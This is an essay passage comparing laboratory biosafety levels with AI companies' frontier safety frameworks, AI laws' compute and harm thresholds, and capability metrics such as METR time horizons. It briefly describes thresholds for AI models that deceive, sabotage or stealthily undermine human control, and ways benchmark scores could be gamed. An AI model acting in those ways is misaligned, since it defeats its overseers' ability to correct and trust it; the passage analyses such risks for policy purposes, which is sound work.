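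Canada's Level 4 test is much stricter. Engineers bring the room to a pressure difference of 500 pascals, and at least half of that difference must remain after 20 minutes in two consecutive tests. For a room this size, that means a leak of about 0.1 liters per second at 250 pascals, or a twentieth of the strictest Level 3 figure.

The Australian limit is the same for every room, so a builder who doubles a room's size has to make it roughly twice as airtight per square meter. Ziegler and Tremblay consider this unreasonable, but they record two arguments for it. A fixed limit pushes designers toward small rooms, which are safer, and if larger rooms were allowed to leak more, all of that leakage could escape through one crack and endanger someone during fumigation.

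Few laboratories meet the recommended figure. In a 2009 study of 18 Australian Level 3 facilities, Gordon McGurk could not successfully test two because of their structure. Of the other 16, ten met the upper limit and two met the recommended figure.

Ziegler and Tremblay suggest the greenhouse figure as a general standard, partly because it is demanding but achievable with ordinary building methods. About 55% of the rooms in their data met it. One of their aims was to settle arguments between owners and contractors about whether a wall is sealed. A number chosen this way can do that, but it doesn't measure how much gas a person in the next room would breathe.

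### Yes, no or not applicable

Much of BSL-3 is procedural. The laboratory must control access, train staff, give them protective clothing and have a way for them to report exposures. Staff must carry live samples in two nested containers. An inspector can check records of all this, but nobody measures how carefully people work from day to day.

The inspection produces few numbers. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual verification checklist, which is tied to the sixth edition of BMBL, has 13 items, each answered yes, no or not applicable. Inspectors record whether the laboratory has confirmed inward airflow, tested its alarms, repaired cracks and had its cabinets certified. One item covers filters on the room's exhaust "if present", since not every US BSL-3 laboratory has them. The program's policy recommends calibrating the pressure gauges every year but doesn't require it.

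Yes-or-no answers make it easier for two inspectors to agree, but they do not show how close a laboratory came to failing. The legal requirement behind all 13 items is also purely verbal, stating that containment must be "sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". The checklist gives "sufficient" a practical meaning but sets no cut-off.

### Who certifies a BSL-3 laboratory

No single body in the United States certifies laboratories as BSL-3. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", though it notes that some people use it as one.

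The manual becomes binding in particular circumstances. The Federal Select Agent Program inspects laboratories that hold organisms on its list. Under a separate CDC policy, laboratories that import organisms requiring BSL-3 must have ducted ventilation. NIH's own guidelines for genetic engineering are more flexible about buildings. According to the text reproduced by the University of South Carolina, many existing facilities lack some recommended Level 3 features, such as directional airflow, but routine work there may still be acceptably safe.

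The bacterium that causes tuberculosis isn't a select agent, so the new room could open without the program inspecting it. The university would probably check it under its own rules. The University of California's *High-Containment Facility Operations, Maintenance, & Validation Standard* (2025) requires validation every year, including fan and power failure tests. It refers to ANSI/ASSP Z9.14, an American standard for testing BSL-3 ventilation, but each campus decides which parts of that standard apply and sets the acceptance criteria through its own risk assessment. Campus staff or a hired contractor can do the testing. A local committee may approve exceptions, although lack of money can't be the main reason.

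In ISO/IEC terminology, this is self-declaration, even if an independent certifier has tested the cabinet. NIH similarly has one of its own divisions validate its BSL-3 facilities.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has criticized this system. GAO counted 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC in 2008 and found that no single regulator was responsible for biosafety in all high-containment laboratories (cited in The Scientist). In 2013 it still found no national standards for designing, building, commissioning or operating them. It warned that laboratories could therefore follow "local requirements", which would make safety hard to assess and guarantee (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2013).

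Australia's national gene technology regulator certifies Physical Containment Level 3 facilities and typically inspects them before granting or renewing a certificate, according to OGTR's *Guidance for certification of a PC3 facility* (2022). Certification covers work with genetically modified organisms up to Risk Group 3. Canada had a list of tests and pass criteria for certification by 2005, according to Tradeline (2005). In Britain, guidance from the workplace safety regulator describes minimum measures for Containment Levels 2 and 3 (HSE, 2019). Whether a "Level 3" laboratory has a government certificate or only its owner's assurance may therefore depend on the country.

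Recent US policy has focused more on experiments than on the laboratories where they are done. An executive order in May 2025 paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible in specified ways, until a new oversight policy was in place. The order defines this research by its possible results, so a higher biosafety level doesn't exempt an experiment. This is consistent with treating hazard separately from containment, since a laboratory can meet every BSL-3 criterion and still be unsuitable for a particular experiment, and some experiments may be unsuitable for any laboratory.

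### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

The 2004 edition of the WHO manual used four biosafety levels. The fourth edition, from 2020, replaced them with core requirements for every laboratory, heightened control measures for riskier work and maximum containment measures for the most dangerous work. According to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, whether the stricter measures apply depends on a risk assessment and the nature of the work.

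On its page for the *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, WHO argues that risk assessment lets laboratories match their precautions to the actual risk, use resources better and give more people access to testing. Suppose a clinic tests sputum for tuberculosis with a kit that kills the bacteria in the first step. If staff choose the biosafety level by the organism's risk group, the clinic may need a BSL-3 room. A risk assessment might call only for good technique and a well-ventilated bench, which the clinic can afford to maintain. Tradeline reports that rechecking a BSL-3 laboratory's engineering controls, just one of six groups of maintenance tasks, takes about 24 hours of labor.

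A weakness of WHO's method is that it depends on someone doing the assessment well. It combines verbal categories of likelihood and severity in a matrix, so two assessors can reach different answers from the same facts. The clinics with the most to gain from the method may also have the fewest people qualified to make the judgement. A fixed level is also useful to outsiders, because a funder or an inspector who reads "BSL-3" knows at least which features to expect, whereas "heightened control measures" could mean one extra precaution or several.

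Vehicle regulators made a similar trade when they moved from the cut-in formula to safety cases. For laboratories, a reasonable compromise is to keep the levels as packages of minimum features and let a documented risk assessment justify departures in either direction. BMBL comes close, since it keeps four levels but calls risk assessment its core principle. WHO (2021) describes its manual as a de facto global standard on which countries build national policies, so the change could still spread.

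### What Anthropic borrowed

In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, which it modeled loosely on biosafety levels. As with biosafety levels, greater danger requires stricter safeguards, which for AI models include protection against theft and misuse. Later versions of Anthropic's policy distinguished capability thresholds from the safeguards they trigger, much as biosafety distinguishes risk groups from biosafety levels.

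The analogy is weakest at the choice of level. A microbiologist planning to work with tuberculosis can look up how it spreads, how often it kills and which treatments exist, and then choose a suitable laboratory before ordering a sample. An AI developer has to train a new model before testing what it can do, and the tests can make a dangerous model look safe if elicitation (the prompting, tools and extra training used to bring out a model's best performance) is weak. The model therefore needs some protection before anyone knows which level it belongs at.

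Microbiologists sometimes face the same problem when the risk of a new or altered organism is unknown. Under BMBL's cautious approach, BSL-4 covers both agents known to be deadly and related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown. Anthropic was similarly cautious in May 2025, when it applied its Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

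## Danger thresholds in AI company frameworks and in law

Anthropic was the first developer to publish a frontier safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) finds growing agreement that these policies should cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behavior.

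### Five companies' wording

The table compares five companies. Four rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, covering Google DeepMind's models) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The xAI row uses the cut-offs in its August 2025 framework, which it has since revised. Words in quotation marks need interpretation, and the last column lists any numbers.

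| Company and edition | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy or AI research | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make weapons with "serious potential" for catastrophe | No threshold | "Highly relied on", with "moderate capacity" for subterfuge, so that disastrous sabotage is "plausible" | Only for AI research, such as a doubled pace of progress |
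| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | "Meaningful" help for novices in making known threats | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or finds and exploits "relevant" flaws | Like giving each researcher a "highly performant" mid-career assistant | None at this level |
| Google, April 2026 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at "severe scale" | "Sufficient" help with "high impact" attacks to add the same | Stealthy and aware enough that it might be "significantly undermining human control" | None |
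| Meta, April 2026 | Would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario | Same general rule | Same general rule | None in the rule |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers under 1 in 20 restricted queries | Same | Dishonest in under 1 in 2 cases on a benchmark | Both cut-offs |

These are the latest editions for the first four. Meta announced its current framework on April 8 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version, but OpenAI was still applying the 2025 wording in September.

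Most of the thresholds depend on an adjective or an adverb. Google's are also nearly circular, because its framework defines a critical capability level as one where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and then defines the level for cyberattacks as enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Testers have to find out which abilities to look for from Google's internal threat scenarios. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

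Even companies whose thresholds seem to agree may measure a model against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that adds little to what people could do in 2023 might add a lot to what they could do in 2021, so it could cross one company's threshold and not another's even if the companies agree on the facts.

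The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. If a model reaches OpenAI's top cyber level, the company halts development until it has specified good enough safeguards. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Google can find a risky release acceptable partly because other public models are just as capable and less protected, whereas the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit does not depend on how safe competitors' aircraft are.

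Meta has softened its language on stopping development. In the earlier version of its framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The equivalent sentence in the 2026 version omits those words and refers the reader to a table of measures.

### xAI's benchmark scores

xAI went furthest towards numbers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February of that year, proposed a cut-off on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory skills. The cut-off was a placeholder, "X% (e.g. 15%)", and beside it xAI gave the average score of expert virologists, 22.1%.

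By August, xAI (2025) had a framework with numerical cut-offs, which the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. The MASK benchmark compares what a model states when it has a reason to lie with its answer to a neutral question.

Anyone with the same questions can check these cut-offs, which isn't true of the other four companies' thresholds. But these cut-offs are based on how often the model misbehaves, whereas the other companies' thresholds concern what it can do. A model able to design a pathogen would pass if it refused 96% of the time. A refusal rate is a reasonable measure for a safeguard, but a patient attacker can succeed much more often than the average suggests. If a model answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted queries, and each rewording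 of a question is an independent attempt, someone who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of getting an answer.

The MASK cut-off is even stranger, because a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and pass. xAI also made an exception to it when releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, writing that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The critic points out that xAI's rule contained no such condition, and argues that even compliance "provides little evidence of safety". That seems right about these numbers, but it is less persuasive as an argument against numbers in general, since the critic could spot the exception only because xAI had written down a figure.

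xAI has revised the framework since. xAI (2025) issued a December edition to comply with California law, and xAI (2026) follows the safety chapter of a European code in its June edition.

### "Many hardened systems"

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether Astra, a model it was developing, met its "Critical" cyber threshold. A model can meet it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule this out.

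Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the threshold met. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen these vulnerabilities during training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 more recent ones, all in the same browser component. While working on them, Astra found and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

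This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. Whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI gave no score that would have settled the question. OpenAI took the cautious reading and treated the threshold as met, but a less cautious company could have used the word "many" to justify waiting.

The required response was also open to interpretation. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that OpenAI hadn't specified its safeguards for the Critical level. The framework called for halting development until it had. OpenAI instead paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls and delayed parts of the model's development and release. The post that declared the threshold met also declared the safeguards sufficient for release, so the full halt never had to begin. The model was released on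 September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### Anthropic's first numbers

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, relied more on numbers than its current one does. Its tests for autonomy used tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. It also required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level at which a test triggered a warning and the level at which a model became dangerous. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

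The buffer was an early-warning threshold, set low enough to leave time to respond. If a dangerous ability would appear at 60 units of effective compute, the warning should come at 10. Anthropic tested its models at least every time effective compute grew fourfold, so a model tested just below 10 units would be tested again before it reached 40, which is still well below 60. Elsewhere in its policy, Anthropic supposes for illustration that effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months.

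The arithmetic works only if someone knows what a model at 10 units would score when the danger lies at 60. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't produce confident predictions. Staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company also reported smaller lapses, including a round of tests that was three days late and tests that lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk.

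In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling would affect results. It also dropped a rule that testers should spend 1% of the training compute on elicitation. The company said that specific methods go out of date and that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to support a precise buffer.

The task lengths, by contrast, were precise but marked the wrong level of danger. A tester can time an expert, so "2 to 8 hours" was a usable number. But Anthropic concluded that autonomous abilities at the levels it had first considered didn't warrant its Level 3 safeguards. Reaching those levels would now prompt more testing and faster preparation instead.

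Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. It withdrew the promise in March 2025 because, it wrote, thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be nearly able to help with bioweapons but far from able to run a research laboratory, and a single level number can't represent both.

### The February 2026 rewrite

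According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, removed that unconditional commitment. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It also promises a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not "hard commitments".

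Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. One was a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests in biology, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but unclear evidence doesn't persuade them.

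Governments had also moved slowly, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards for higher levels on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

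These reasons support different changes. Ambiguity is a good reason to stop treating test results as a yes or a no. It isn't a reason to drop the pause, because a company could pause whenever it can't rule out the danger. Anthropic had already applied stricter safeguards on that basis. The argument for dropping the pause depends on competition, because it claims that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than by stopping. The obvious objection is that a promise to stop matters most when rivals are close behind, since that is when a company is most tempted to continue.

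Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation Anthropic uses to justify rewriting its framework. Anthropic says it could still pause in such a race and would strongly consider doing so, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

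The policy also gives up a common standard. Safety levels came with lists of required controls, which Anthropic now calls "overly rigid" for future models. It says developers should instead make a strong argument that their systems are safe, as a carmaker does with a safety case. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of a good argument "may be very different from another's". For now, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate.

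### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it would accept.

A full statement of risk tolerance would be a risk threshold, which specifies both a severity and a probability of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives no probability, requiring only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google promises to bring risk to an "acceptable level" without specifying a severity or a probability.

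The graders chose the criteria and the weights. A company could also reasonably argue that it makes no sense to borrow a probability limit from nuclear engineers, who have decades of data on pumps and valves. Aviation lends that argument some support, since its one-in-a-billion limit depended on an arbitrary assumption of 100 failure types. But regulators could examine that assumption and calculate what it meant for a fleet, which nobody can do with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

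Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all revised their frameworks since the study. The revisions probably wouldn't raise Anthropic's or Google's score on this item much, because neither company has added a probability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader comparison by an advocacy group, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade even though the company doesn't state how much risk it accepts. The index graded OpenAI highest for risk assessment and gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

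### The numbers in the statutes

Legislators have been much readier to write down figures, though for different things.

| Law | Training operations | Size of developer | Harm that counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | No floor | No figure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
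| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10<sup>26</sup>, costing over $100 million | Over $100 million spent on training compute | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million | As in California |

New York's original bill also covered models made by "distillation" (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one) if the distillation cost over $5 million. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and largely adopts California's approach.

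The harm figures in law are far lower than the companies' own. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California law, but OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" requires thousands of casualties. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and addresses California's definition in separate compliance documents. xAI adopted the state's definition in its own framework.

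California's definition also uses a number for severity and an adjective for probability. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the harm. Lawyers could disagree about whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of 60 deaths is material, even though 60 exceeds the threshold of 50.

The law does not set a capability threshold either. It lets large developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but requires them to publish how they define and assess those thresholds. The state can penalize a company for not following its published framework, so the adjectives in that framework have some legal force. This also gives companies a reason to prefer adjectives to numbers, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

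### Europe's measurable tiers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring what the companies leave out. The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign the Code.

Signatories must define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be "measurable" and defined by a model's capabilities, though signatories may also include its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so that a developer always has a next tier defined. Anthropic's early policy risked lacking one because it left its higher levels largely undefined. Developers must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier,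 and allow a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards.

The Code doesn't give a unit, a cut-off or a size for the margin. "Measurable" could mean that a test yields a number and the tier begins at a stated value, or only that tests supply evidence for a judgement. Google's cyber threshold would not be measurable in the first sense but might be in the second. The stricter reading would help an outside checker more, but it could lead companies to choose whatever is easy to score, as xAI's cut-offs show.

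### Why law counts operations

An engineer can estimate training compute before training starts. For most language models, it is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That puts it well above the European line and well below the Californian one. Engineers might disagree over whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate training data, but they would rarely disagree by a factor of ten.

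Capability does not offer the same certainty, because developers can test it only after training, and the company being regulated usually runs the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) argues that capability is a better proxy for risk than compute. Capability is therefore a better basis for choosing safeguards, but a law must also define which companies it covers, and a company needs to know whether it is covered before it has a model to test.

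Revenue is easier still to verify, because accountants already check it, but it has almost nothing to do with danger. A startup that has raised $5 billion and sold nothing falls below California's $500 million revenue floor, even if it trains the most capable model in the world. It would still have to report serious incidents, but not publish a safety framework. The floor spares small companies paperwork, but it tracks risk only while the most dangerous models belong to companies with large sales.

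### How compute loses its link to capability

A fixed compute limit becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less. Anthropic's illustration of ninefold yearly growth assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years and one month. A model could then have the abilities that worried California's legislators while using only a tenth of the compute needed for their law to apply.

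Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability, since a small model can acquire abilities that took far more compute to create. Letting a model work longer on each question also weakens the link, because this can improve its answers without more training. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the training compute total, but not the compute used when customers run the model.

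As chips get cheaper, more developers also cross the threshold with models that are ordinary by then, and regulators have more paperwork to read about systems that pose little danger. Raising the threshold would reduce this burden but let more of the efficient models through, and lowering it would do the reverse, so no single value fixes both problems.

The EU partly allows for this by treating 10<sup>25</sup> as a presumption. A developer above the line can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the number without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Anthropic, which needs only its board's approval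 to change its policy, issued five versions between February and July 2026.

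## Whether AI capability scores can carry a pass mark

A law that limited models by capability instead of training compute would need a way to score capability. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. A regulator could set a threshold of "above 40 hours" on the first or "above 160" on the second, whereas company frameworks describe capability levels with adjectives.

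### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark, asking them to finish as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

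The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log<sub>2</sub>(t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and METR estimates a and b for each model. A larger a moves the curve towards longer tasks, and a larger b makes p fall more steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log<sub>2</sub>(t) is a/b. For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

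The table shows what the curve implies for an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and b equal to 0.6.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 10% | 127 hours |

METR publishes only the 50% and 80% figures. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the estimate a lot.

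The 10 hours in a 10-hour horizon is how long the task takes people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows the code.

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore only a proxy for how hard a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that it is a good proxy across METR's 228 software tasks, but cites other work in which it predicted success poorly on video understanding and on a broad range of paid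 work. A cut-off in hours chosen for software may therefore be useless for biology.

### Combining benchmarks into an index

A single benchmark can compare models only for a short time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, so the benchmark can't distinguish them. The same happens at 100%. Their solution was to link many benchmarks through one equation:

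score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

To get from scores to capabilities, Epoch has to run the equation backwards:

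C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

In an example from *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), model A scores 88% on a benchmark and model B scores 27%. With α equal to 1, A is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2 units, above the benchmark's difficulty. B is about 1 unit below it, so the capability gap is 3 units. If α were 2, the same scores would give a gap of 1.5.

Epoch can't estimate a benchmark's slope from that benchmark alone, so it estimates every C, D and α together, using about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, although a typical model has results on only a minority of the benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions, as they are for Celsius. GPT-5's score was originally 2.7 and is now 150 because Epoch changed the scale.

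### Why "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning

Gregory Lewis's essay, published in August 2026, argues that these scores put models in roughly the right order but have no justified units. The size of each gap between models in the index depends on the assumed logistic curve. Under that curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark is nearly five times as large an improvement as going from 50% to 60%, whereas the two improvements are equal under a straight line. The data can't show which is right, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explains 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve explains 86.4%.

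Lewis concedes that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Developers began releasing "reasoning" models around 2024, and many of the new benchmarks tested reasoning. Both the index and time horizons seem to rise faster from about then, and Lewis suspects that the change in tests explains part of the acceleration, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. But any claim about a change of pace, such as METR's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), depends on a point on the index representing the same gain in capability throughout.

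Time horizons seem to avoid the problem because hours are real units with a true zero. The newsletter Understanding AI used them to call GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2's, since GPT-5 could handle tasks of about three hours and GPT-2 tasks of about two seconds.

Lewis compares two ways to interpret the same measurements. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon's length, that single update was a bigger advance than all the progress in AI before it. If each doubling counts as an equal step, the update was worth 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Lewis leans towards doublings, because the time people need also seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

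Even doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did.

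### What a cut-off needs

The best reply to Lewis is that a pass mark doesn't need units. An examiner can fail everyone below 40% without believing that a score of 80% shows twice as much knowledge. To set a pass mark for AI capability, a regulator needs a score that rises with danger and evidence of where on the scale the danger starts.

This answers the objection about units, but the evidence is hard to get. The cook learned by burning bread, but trial and error is too dangerous a way to find the cut-off for biological weapons, so developers have to infer it from expert judgement or from experiments on harmless substitutes. Lewis makes a related point about forecasts that extrapolate a trend to a chosen milestone, such as a one-month time horizon. The forecast can be sound even if nobody has tested whether the milestone is connected to anything people care about.

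A general index can also misrank models for a particular danger. Suppose one model scores 95% on a coding benchmark and 45% on a biology benchmark, while another scores 60% and 70%. If the two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, the first model gets the higher index. A limit on the index meant to prevent bioweapons could then cover the first model but not the second, which is better at biology. A regulator would do better with a separate score for each danger, even though each score would use less data.

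Training can also break the link between a score and general ability. *How to game the METR plot* observes that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most, many of them cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A developer could train on similar exercises, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the horizon. Developers might do this without intending to game the score, because customers pay for these skills. A cut-off set using earlier models might then no longer correspond to the same general ability.

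The method itself occasionally ranks models in the wrong order. When someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every short task it had failed, its time horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. A measure that can fall when a model does better is a bad basis for a legal limit. Fitting one slope to all models, as Nguyen and Fithian do in their baseline, should mostly fix this.

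Units matter again when a rule includes a safety margin. If a scale only ranks models, "half the dangerous level" is as meaningless as "half a level" of driving automation. Europe's Code of Practice requires a margin, so developers who use these scores have to decide how far apart two scores are as well as which is higher.

### Running out of tasks

METR can locate the 50% point well only if its suite includes plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and the data would look much the same.

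In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, nobody could have told from this estimate whether the model exceeded it. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

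METR can add harder tasks, but this changes the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The estimates changed, though most stayed within the old intervals. A rule that sets a limit in hours should therefore specify the version of the test, and someone would have to reset the limit whenever METR changes the test.

METR extended the scale again on November 20, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

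The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can run a week-long research project, where much of the work is deciding what to try.

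### What human baselines cost

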